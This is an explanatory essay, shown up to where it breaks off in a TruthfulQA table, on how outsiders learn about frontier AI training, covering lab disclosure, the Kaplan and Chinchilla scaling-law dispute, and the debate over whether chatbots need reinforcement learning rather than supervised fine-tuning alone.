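# How beliefs about frontier AI training form when few can run the experiments

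## Who can run frontier training experiments, and what everyone else can see

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limits of capability and computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Training one of their models takes a great deal of money, data and specialised hardware, and the companies publish little about how they do it. Everyone else, including most AI safety researchers, learns about frontier training indirectly, from company reports, interviews, leaks and gossip, or from experiments on much smaller models. An outsider here is anyone without access to the training run that a claim is about, so an engineer at one lab is an outsider to another lab's runs.

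Suppose an employee of one of these labs says on a podcast that reinforcement learning is essential for a model that reasons well. The speaker may be right, and is certainly better placed to know than the listener. But the claim depends on how well the model would have reasoned if the lab had left out reinforcement learning and spent the same effort on something else. An outsider usually can't tell whether the lab trained such a model, how big it was, or how hard anyone tried to make the alternative work, so they don't know whether the speaker is describing an experimental result or an impression shared within the lab.

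### The stages of training

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training changes the weights, which changes the probabilities. Training methods differ mainly in which outputs they make more probable, and the question "What is 17 × 24?", whose answer is 408, can illustrate all of them.

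Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. The model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and each time the training program adjusts the weights to make the true next token more probable. The program is trying to reduce the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Suppose the text contains a worked calculation ending in 408, treated here as a single token. If the model gave 408 a probability of 2%, the loss at that point is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. At 90% it would be about 0.1. This stage produces a base model. Asked for 17 × 24, a base model may well reply 408, but it may also continue with "What is 18 × 24?", because questions in its training text often appear in lists of questions.

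All training after pretraining is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but on different text. Someone writes example answers, such as "17 × 24 = 340 + 68 = 408", and training makes the model more likely to reproduce them token by token, without requiring it to come up with its own answers.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the model tries an arithmetic problem eight times and gets the correct answer, 408, three times. One common method gives each right answer 1 point and each wrong answer 0, then subtracts the average, which here is 0.375. The right answers end up at +0.625, so training raises their probability, and the wrong ones end up at −0.375, so training lowers theirs. Nobody has to write an example answer. But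 if all eight attempts are wrong, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem with this method.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, perhaps a bare "408" and one that shows the working, and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model to predict those preferences, and its predictions provide the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program sets the score by checking whether the final number is 408, regardless of how pleasant the answer is to read. This works for mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and labs use it to train models that write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

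Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer collects a stronger model's answers to 17 × 24 and many thousands of other questions, then trains a weaker model on them. If the developer can see only the text, this is SFT on examples written by a model. If the developer can also see the stronger model's probabilities (say, 97% on 408 and 1% on 418), the weaker model can learn to match the full distribution. Distillation makes a model's history hard to reconstruct, because a model that has never been through RL can pick up habits that the stronger model got from RL.

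### Why a finished model cannot settle the matter

A finished model that answers 408 and shows tidy working may have learned the multiplication in pretraining, the layout from SFT or human raters, and its reliability from RLVR. Or nearly all of this may have come from another model's worked solutions, mixed into the pretraining text. Nobody can tell from the answer alone which recipe the lab used. Even with a complete list of the lab's training steps, one could not tell whether a particular step was essential, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

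Finding out how a training choice affects a model takes a controlled comparison between two training runs that differ in only one thing. A lab could take one base model, train one copy with RL and another with SFT on the same questions with the same amount of computation, and test both on questions that weren't in the training data. Both methods have settings to tune, and if the lab spends a month tuning RL and an afternoon tuning SFT, the result mostly reflects the difference in tuning. A small difference may also be luck, so careful experimenters repeat the runs. If the claim is about pretraining, the lab has to rerun that stage, which is the expensive one.

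IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025): $4 million for processing data, $2 million for searching for good settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for post-training and related experiments. If the data and settings carry over, another pretraining run with one thing changed would cost about $2 million, and a comparison confined to post-training would cost less. But Granite 3 8B has only 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Of the thirteen companies that Wan and colleagues examined, only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gave a total cost. These disclosures are not enough to work out what the same comparison would cost at the frontier.

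The expense presumably limits the labs too. A company has good reason to train its largest model once and test variants at smaller sizes. If it does, the employee on the podcast may also be extrapolating, though from better experiments than an outsider has.

Other expensive sciences manage the cost by dividing the labour. In drug research, universities can look for promising compounds at a reasonable cost and leave the clinical trials to industry. Neil Thompson, a researcher at MIT, told MIT Sloan that with AI "you can't break it apart in an easy way", because new functions have to be added on top of the whole existing model. That seems right for pretraining, but somewhat less so for post-training, where a university group can start from a model that someone else has already paid for.

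### What the companies disclose

Outsiders who can't rerun the training may still be able to read about it. The best measure of how much companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have compiled since 2023. They check each company against 100 indicators, such as whether it states the amount of computation in the final training run, and award a point for every adequate disclosure. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found it had dropped to 40.

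Some of that drop comes from changes in how the scores were measured. The team rewrote the test between the two editions. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, only 9 stayed the same, and many of the rest became stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team's own summary, also includes four newcomers, with scores of 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. The other nine companies average about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and the team had to rely on public documents for Anthropic and five others.

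Still, the companies did withdraw some information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations) but not in 2025. About half the companies name all their training stages and explain the purpose of each, fewer than before. The low scores on training hardly depend on the comparison year. The table shows the percentage of available points that seven of the companies earned in the areas closest to training.

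| Company | How it acquired data | What the data contains | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 11% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 26% |

Wan and colleagues add that developers disclose least about compute for the models that, by outside estimates, probably used the most. They attribute some of the silence on data to copyright lawsuits and some of the silence on compute to competition. But they also cite IBM, which scored 95 overall, as a sign that companies largely choose how open to be. IBM is an awkward example because it doesn't compete for the most capable model, so it gives away less by describing how it trains.

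Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are only a partial help to outsiders. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release such models, yet both score in the bottom half of the Index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. The same report puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones, so an outsider with some hardware can run a real experiment by trying SFT or RL on a strong model. But the outsider can't find out how the model was trained before its release. If its pretraining text included another model's reasoning, a little further training may look much more powerful than it is.

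### What reaches the research literature

The companies used to share more of their research. For about a decade, they recruited academics partly by promising to let them keep publishing. That changed after ChatGPT came out, and in early 2024 Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that leading firms were asking employees to keep results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

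Publication counts loosely fit that account. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) tracks funding instead of authorship and finds a similar rise and fall. Industry funded less than 2% of papers in 2015 and more than 11% in 2020, and the share then fell by about a seventh.

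OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still publish, and neither study shows that labs have gone silent. The number of papers at the five conferences increased tenfold over the decade, so a smaller share can still mean more papers. Citations to industry-funded work have risen since 2020, and its funders now depend less on top conferences to get it noticed. Paper counts also don't measure what the papers leave out, which matters most here.

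Coakley and colleagues found that since 2018, papers with industry authors have tended to document their methods better than purely academic ones, even though companies are reportedly becoming more secretive. They suggest this may be a selection effect, in which companies still send essentially academic work to conferences, with code and data that no longer give anyone a competitive advantage. If so, the published record can become more reproducible (they estimate that 64% of empirical papers were reproducible in 2024, up from 28% in 2014) while the work closest to frontier training stops being published.

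Academic papers also tend to test models weaker than the best ones publicly available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They compared each paper's models with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points and growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points below Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model from a higher tier.

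The size of that gap is less certain than its direction. Most papers don't report when testing took place, so the audit had to estimate the dates. In the 746 papers that do give a date and whose models have a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor don't know why researchers chose the models they did, or whether newer ones would have changed any particular result. They estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general when the researchers had tested particular models.

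All of these papers test existing models, often through a paid service that anyone can use. Experiments on training need access to the weights and far more computation, so they are unlikely to use models any closer to the frontier than the ones in these papers.

### How training knowledge travels

People who can't run frontier training experiments still learn a good deal about them in other ways. Companies publish technical reports and system cards that describe some of a new model's training and testing. Developers of open-weight models sometimes explain a method well enough for others to copy it, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its reasoning model R1. Staff give talks, appear on podcasts and post online, and journalists obtain leaks. Engineers who change employers take what they know with them, within the limits of their contracts. Outsiders also probe models for traces of how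 they were made, and run proxy experiments, which are tests on a small or open model that they treat as evidence about frontier training.

Outsiders can try to repeat a published recipe, but they usually can't do the same with a podcast remark, because the speaker rarely gives the size of the model or describes the alternative. Rumours have the further problem that three people telling the same story may all have heard it from the same engineer.

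In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris estimated how much outsiders miss. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation outside the labs. He compared having the private information that comes with a job at a frontier lab to having a crystal ball that showed everything he would know n months from now, rumours included. He then asked how large n would have to be for the two to be equally useful for making AI go well. His median guess was 2.5 months. Lab employees he had asked gave similar answers, though he didn't run a proper survey.

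He reached this conclusion by judgement, after reviewing what insiders know. He thinks their largest advantage is in safety work, where they know how labs train current models to behave, what goes wrong, and how labs fix it. He says very little is public about character training, for example, which shapes a model's personality and values. Early knowledge of what new models can do matters less than it used to. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months, but competition now pushes companies to release sooner. He ranks algorithms and architecture last, partly because open-weight models stay close behind and reveal much about methods such as RL.

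Frontier AI companies keep some projects secret even from most of their own staff. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee probably knows enough to close more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher like him and the chief executive. Employees rely on rumour about other companies, much as he does. He has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew about using RL on chains of thought.

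Shlegeris says he is not very sure of the number, and that he is unusually well connected. He talks to lab researchers all the time, and some occasionally tell him things that sound like leaks. The number could be several times larger for a doctoral student with no friends at a lab. Shlegeris also thinks the labs hold few important secrets, but however many people he knows, he can count only the secrets that have since come out, and he qualifies the claim with "as far as we know".

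The estimate covers everything useful for making AI go well, but Shlegeris is less comfortable with how much outsiders know about particular training claims. He wishes he knew more about how labs train their reasoning models, especially whether training on the final answer also shapes the chain of thought. He also expects the overall gap to widen if AI starts to speed up AI research, since a company with a solid lead would have less reason to release its models and gossip might stop reaching outsiders.

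## The rule for balancing model size and data, 2020 to 2024

A lab usually knows in advance how much computation it can use to train a model. It can use that computation for more parameters or more tokens, and since it can rarely train its largest model twice, it has to choose the split from smaller runs. The record of how beliefs about the best split formed is unusually complete, because two labs published their experiments and outsiders later worked out why the results disagreed.

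The trade-off comes from a simple estimate of cost:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and training takes about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. With C fixed, doubling N therefore halves D.

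### Two published rules

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI gave the first influential answer in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the best model size grew roughly as C^0.73. Given the compute estimate, the best amount of data grows only as C^0.27. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

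All ten also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, four months later. In it, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) cited the smooth improvement with scale as a reason to expect more from a larger model, and trained one with 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times the largest in Kaplan's experiments. Other companies followed, and by early 2022 they had trained models with 178, 280 and 530 billion parameters, all on roughly 300 billion tokens, the same amount as GPT-3.

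Then DeepMind published a different rule. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and data should both grow roughly as C^0.5. The two rules give quite different advice to a lab whose budget has just grown:

| Growth in compute | Kaplan: model size | Kaplan: data | Hoffmann: model size | Hoffmann: data |
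|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | × 5.4 | × 1.9 | × 3.2 | × 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | × 155 | × 6.5 | × 32 | × 32 |

Hoffmann and colleagues reached their exponent in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and picked out the best model at each level of compute, which gave 0.50. They also fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss, which gave 0.49. Their third method fitted a formula to the results of all these runs and gave 0.46:

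L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average loss per token. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, which shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, which shrinks as the data grows. The researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from the runs.

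The formula also gives the best split between model size and data. Making the model 1% larger and the data 1% smaller leaves the training compute C unchanged, lowers the size term by about α percent and raises the data term by about β percent. At the best split these two changes cancel, so α times the size term equals β times the data term. The best model size therefore grows as C raised to the power β/(α+β), an exponent that equals one half when α and β are equal.

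### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind already had Gopher, a large model of the older kind. The new analysis implied that the same compute would have been better used on a model about a quarter of the size, so Hoffmann and colleagues trained one, Chinchilla. The table compares the two models. Its loss terms use the unrounded constants from the original fit (E = 1.693). MMLU is a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

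| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Compute by 6ND | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Size term, A/N^α | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| Data term, B/D^β | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Predicted loss | 1.97 | 1.92 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

The two models used the same compute by DeepMind's more detailed count. Chinchilla's extra training text helps it more than its smaller size hurts it. The predicted difference in loss looks tiny, but Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on only four. It also needs only about a quarter of the other model's computation for each token it writes. Chinchilla beat the 530-billion-parameter model too, on most of the tests they shared.

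The comparison was imperfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens, and a different mix of the same data sources. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at that scale. They ran a cleaner test at about a six-hundredth of the compute, training one model of the size given by Kaplan's rule (4.7 billion parameters) and one of the size given by their own (2.8 billion). The smaller model finished with the lower loss. Together with the 400 smaller runs, this is strong evidence for the new rule.

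If twenty tokens per parameter is right, GPT-3's training budget would have been better used on a model with about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. For two years, then, the published rule was a poor guide to how good a model could be with a given training budget.

### Whether other labs already knew

People at Anthropic and OpenAI may have had a better guide, the Chinchilla scaling laws, before DeepMind published them. Shlegeris, who put the value of inside information at about 2.5 months, writes that they did. He counts the laws among the few algorithmic secrets that mattered for safety, because knowing them would have helped outsiders predict AI progress.

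This is second-hand testimony. Shlegeris is well placed to hear such things, but he doesn't give a source or a date, or say how many people knew. He also doesn't say whether the two companies had run the experiments themselves or had only heard about DeepMind's. If they had only heard about them, they had no independent confirmation of the result.

Some circumstantial support dates from before DeepMind's paper came out. In 2021, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took questions at an online meetup. The Decoder's *OpenAI*, a news story based on notes one attendee posted, reported him saying that GPT-4 probably wouldn't be much larger than GPT-3 but would use much more compute. Because C ≈ 6ND, a model of similar size that uses much more compute has to train on much more text, which the Chinchilla rule recommends and Kaplan's doesn't. A week after DeepMind's paper appeared, the forum post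 *Is the scaling race finally on* made the same connection and called it very likely that OpenAI had noticed a problem with its own scaling laws.

But there is no recording of the meetup, and the attendee removed the notes at Altman's request. OpenAI could also have had other reasons to avoid a much larger model, such as the cost of serving it to customers. People who followed the matter closely soon had trouble separating what Altman had said from what they had inferred. In a discussion titled *GPT-3 not being trained on even one pass of its training dataset*, one participant asked another whether he remembered Altman saying that OpenAI was training a GPT-3 variant for longer, or had inferred it from the remarks about size and compute. As the questioner remembered it, Altman hadn't said it.

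Shlegeris's claim seems more likely true than not. OpenAI had the means and a strong commercial reason to run the experiments, and Altman's reported remarks are consistent with the claim. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker, since all the hints from 2021 are about OpenAI.

### How outsiders explained the disagreement

The rule was easier to check than the rumour, and one check required no training. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI set out to test the third of DeepMind's methods. They didn't have the data, but DeepMind's paper contained a chart with a coloured dot for each run. They converted the chart to a format that stores every dot's exact position and colour, then read the model size and compute from the position and the loss from the colour. This gave them 240 usable runs out of more than 400, with the loss accurate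 to about 0.01.

When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got different constants. DeepMind's published fit implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should have about 70 training tokens per parameter. The new fit implied about 20, which agrees with DeepMind's other two methods and with the ratio it used to train Chinchilla. With the new constants, Chinchilla's size term is 0.082 and its data term is 0.075. Multiplied by α and β respectively, the two terms are almost equal, as they should be at the best split between model size and data.

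Besiroglu and colleagues also noticed that DeepMind had reported a suspiciously precise exponent, between 0.454 and 0.455. They calculated that a range this narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs. After they published a first version, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper explained that the DeepMind team had averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them, which made the fitting program stop before it found the best values. Rounding made the problem worse, because the paper gave β as 0.28 while a comment left in its source file gave 0.2849, a difference that shifts the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

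The main advice on balancing model size and data held up, but one of the three arguments for it contained a mistake that went uncorrected for two years. Outside researchers found the mistake by studying a chart, without access to DeepMind's computers, and someone at DeepMind helped by confirming the cause.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind attributed Kaplan's different exponent to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Labs normally lower this rate over the course of a run, but Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every model, so their shorter runs ended before the rate had come down. This was a reasonable guess, but DeepMind hadn't tested whether it accounted for the difference.

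Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, did test it. They used more than 900 training runs on models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. First they copied Kaplan's main choices and got nearly the same answer as his raw data, which had given an exponent of 0.88 before his team adjusted it to 0.73. Then they changed one choice after another. These are their exponents on a dataset of web text:

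| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's choices | 0.84 |
| Also count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate on a schedule matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the other settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left it out of their estimate of compute, which made little difference for large models but missed up to 90% of the compute used by the smallest ones. Warmup is the period at the start of a run when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size, so small models needed extra text to get through it. Both choices distorted the results for small models and made the best model size appear to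 grow too fast as compute increased. The final step mostly corrected the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes between updates. Kaplan's batches were so big that the best small runs made only a few hundred updates.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind were right that Kaplan's rule was off, but their explanation accounts for very little of the discrepancy. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final version reached 0.50 without lowering the learning rate during training.

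Pearce and Song (2024) reached part of the same answer with algebra in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They started from DeepMind's loss formula and asked what exponent Kaplan's team would have found if the formula were true. Kaplan's team had left out the embedding parameters, which convert between tokens and the model's internal numbers and make up much of a small model. Leaving out those parameters and using Kaplan's range of model sizes, the pair found that the formula gives an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's published 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

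The two explanations differ on how much the counting mattered. Pearce and Song treat it as the main cause, while Porian and colleagues found that correcting it closed less than half of the gap. They differ partly because Pearce and Song were explaining the adjusted 0.73 and Porian and colleagues mainly the raw 0.88. How much of the gap each correction closes may also depend on the order in which one makes them. Both groups end up at about 0.5.

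One full set of Porian's runs took less than a three-thousandth of the compute that went into Chinchilla. So little compute was enough because the errors were in Kaplan's small experiments, which an outsider could repeat at their original scale. A mistake that showed up only in the largest models would have been much harder to find. Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs with twenty tokens per parameter, which might have favoured the answer they got, but they checked and found that the effect was probably small.

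### Why developers now go past twenty tokens per parameter

The Chinchilla rule minimises the loss for a fixed training budget, but a company that sells access to a model also has to pay to run it. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes, so a smaller model saves money for as long as people use it. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers deliberately train small models on far more text than the rule recommends to reduce this running cost.

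Under the Epoch constants, a model with 35 billion parameters, half the size of Chinchilla, would reach the same loss after about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or roughly 100 per parameter. Training it would take about 30% more compute, but running it would take half as much per token, so the smaller model would use less compute overall after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. A popular model can process that many, so a developer who expects heavy use has good reason to train a smaller model on more data than the rule recommends.

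The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is not always twenty. Porian and colleagues note that one Chinese team found a higher ratio was best for its models, while DeepSeek found that its cleaner data favoured larger models and fewer tokens. Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines elements of Kaplan's and Chinchilla's equations and predicts the loss of unseen runs more accurately in most of its tests. These formulas predict pretraining loss, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and they leave out whatever the lab spends on post-training.

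Frontier labs disclose so little about their compute and data that outsiders mostly don't know how far they depart from the rule. Outsiders can work out why a lab would train past the optimum, but they can't calculate the ratio of training tokens to parameters for its latest model without knowing both numbers.

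## The claim that chatbots need reinforcement learning, 2022 to 2024

Besides the scaling rules for pretraining, outsiders picked up a claim from the labs about post-training, that supervised fine-tuning alone can't produce a good chatbot and developers also need reinforcement learning. The claim began in 2022 as a result about one family of OpenAI models. By the spring of 2023, people were arguing for it on theoretical grounds. In 2024, two unusually detailed post-training recipes showed how much of it developers still followed.

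### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on some 13,000 prompts with example answers. For another set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several of the models' own answers from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Its loss for a pair of answers is

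−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. A lead of one point means the reward model gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being the one a contractor would prefer.

The last stage was RL on 31,000 prompts with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). For each answer y to a prompt x, the model received

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

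Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives the answer, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the SFT model does. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the SFT model, since a reward model can mistakenly give high scores to strange text. The constant β sets the size of the penalty.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning 73% of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For the largest model, reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3,640 for pretraining.

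This is good evidence that the RL stage improved the product, but not that the product needed RL. The RL model had all of the SFT model's training, plus feedback on tens of thousands more prompts and twelve times as much compute as the SFT stage used. Ouyang and colleagues didn't report what would have happened if the contractors had written more example answers instead of giving that feedback.

Outsiders also misjudged which models had been through RL. Many people assumed that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002, a model it sold in 2022, with RLHF, and they blamed RLHF for the model's oddly uniform answers to open questions. The forum post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) corrected this and included an apology for contributing to a "misinformation cascade". At that point OpenAI had published little about the model's training beyond a side note mentioning a "similar but slightly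 different training method". It later explained that it had used SFT on human-written answers and on model outputs that raters had given top marks.

Even well-placed people disagreed about how much RLHF mattered. Paul Christiano worked on early RLHF at OpenAI and co-authored the InstructGPT paper. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he wrote that imitation learning, which is what SFT does, "works nearly as well". A commenter was baffled because he thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which overlooks the SFT stage in OpenAI's published recipe. The discussion also includes the unqualified claim that "supervised fine-tuning is worse", with no experiment to support it. Christiano was better informed than most, but he had left OpenAI at the start of 2021, a year before the InstructGPT paper came out.

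### The argument from Schulman to Goldberg

In a public lecture at UC Berkeley on 19 April 2023, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led the development of PPO, gave a reason to expect SFT to fall short. According to The Decoder's summary, he described a pretrained model as holding a web of facts, which fine-tuning teaches it to turn into answers. Suppose the training examples ask for the genre of *Star Wars* and give the answer "sci-fi". If the model already holds that fact, it learns to state it. Now suppose the examples also ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. The right answer is *Solo*, but if the model has no information about the film, it learns to give an answer it has no basis for.

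The researcher Leo Gao had already made a version of this argument in a December 2021 forum post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. He pointed out that a person who knows more than the model will ask fewer questions and hedge less than the model should. A model that copies this behaviour has to guess what the person knew, and then acts as confidently as if it knew it too.

Many people learned of Schulman's argument from *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023). Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher at Bar-Ilan University, had wondered why anyone would use RL when SFT is so much easier. He had considered two other reasons to use it. One was that SFT penalises a model for wording a correct answer differently from the example, but he found this unconvincing because SFT works well in practice. The other was that SFT trains the model only on good answers, while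 RL can also penalise bad ones. He thought this was part of the explanation, but Schulman's argument, which he wrote "provably holds", persuaded him that RL was required.

Goldberg limited the argument to questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge, such as "What are common causes of flu?" It doesn't cover summarising a supplied text or writing a story. It has three premises:

1. Trainers don't know which facts the model already has.
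2. Some of their example answers will therefore contain facts the model lacks, and SFT on those answers teaches it to make things up.
3. A model that writes its own answers and receives scores for them will get low scores for invented facts, so it learns to rely on what it knows or to decline.

Goldberg went further than Schulman, writing that for these questions "we must use RL training". Schulman thought SFT could teach a model how to express uncertainty and RL could teach it when to do so, but he said many problems remained open. In July 2023, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) included a tutorial on RLHF and an invited talk on it by Schulman.

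### Can trainers find out what a model knows?

The first premise was true of OpenAI's contractors, who wrote answers without checking which questions GPT-3 could already answer. But trainers can check this by asking a model the same question several times and comparing its replies with the correct answer.

Before the Berkeley lecture, Schulman had himself given a reason to expect this to work. He explained on the podcast Talk RL that pretraining pushes a model to make well-calibrated predictions, so that a token it gives a probability of 80% is right about 80% of the time. He inferred that the model must also have the information to judge whole answers, and said that getting models to know what they know "isn't actually that hard", although there were practical difficulties.

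Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) turned this into a training method in *R-Tuning*. They asked a model every question in a training set, then added a statement of confidence to the example answer if the model had been right and a statement of doubt if it had been wrong. They then trained the model on these examples with ordinary SFT. The resulting model was better at distinguishing new questions it could answer from those it couldn't. So SFT can teach a model when to express doubt, as long as someone first tests which questions it answers correctly.

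### Do unfamiliar answers teach a model to make things up?

In the comments under Goldberg's write-up, several readers objected to the second premise. They asked why a model wouldn't learn the new fact from fine-tuning, the way it learns facts in pretraining, if fine-tuning changes all of its weights. Goldberg had partly answered this objection. He accepted that a model might memorise an individual answer without harm, but he worried about the general habit it might pick up from many such examples.

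Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sorted factual questions by how reliably one of Google's models could already answer them, then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets with different shares of unfamiliar facts. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the rest. As it learned them, it gave wrong answers to more of the questions it could previously answer.

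This supports the second premise, but most of the harm came late in training, so the researchers could avoid much of it by stopping early or removing the unfamiliar examples. They also studied short factual answers, which are much simpler than the long replies people expect from a chatbot.

### Does scoring stop a model making things up?

The third premise depends on the scores. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 3. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

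p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when p is above 75%. If wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing always has the higher expected reward. Goldberg suggested a similar reward, with a strong penalty for errors, but he warned that it was hard to get right and that a model might learn to output "I don't know" too often. He also noted that RL can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never outputs it, so he suggested teaching the phrase with some SFT first.

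RLHF as OpenAI practised it gave no such guarantee. Schulman said in the Berkeley lecture that its reward model learned only which of two answers people preferred, which is a poor guide to how much worse a false answer is. Raters often lacked the information to check a claim, and tended to approve of "what sounds right". The abstract of Schulman's ICML talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023), described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, training against such an imperfect reward makes a model better at first and then worse.

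Readers drew opposite conclusions from InstructGPT, which offered some evidence on whether scoring helped. One commenter under Goldberg's write-up pointed to a chart in which the SFT model made things up less often than the RLHF models. Another replied that the chart combined models of different sizes, and that SFT was ahead only at the largest size, and only slightly. Neither mentioned that the chart covers tasks such as summarising, where the answer should come entirely from a supplied text. Goldberg had excluded those tasks from his argument.

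A fairer test is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues reported these results for the largest models, in percent:

| Model | True | True and informative | True, if told to decline when unsure | True and informative, if told to decline when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4 | 25.1 | 43.8 | 24.2 |
| SFT | 51.5 | 27.1 | 85.2 | 20.6 |
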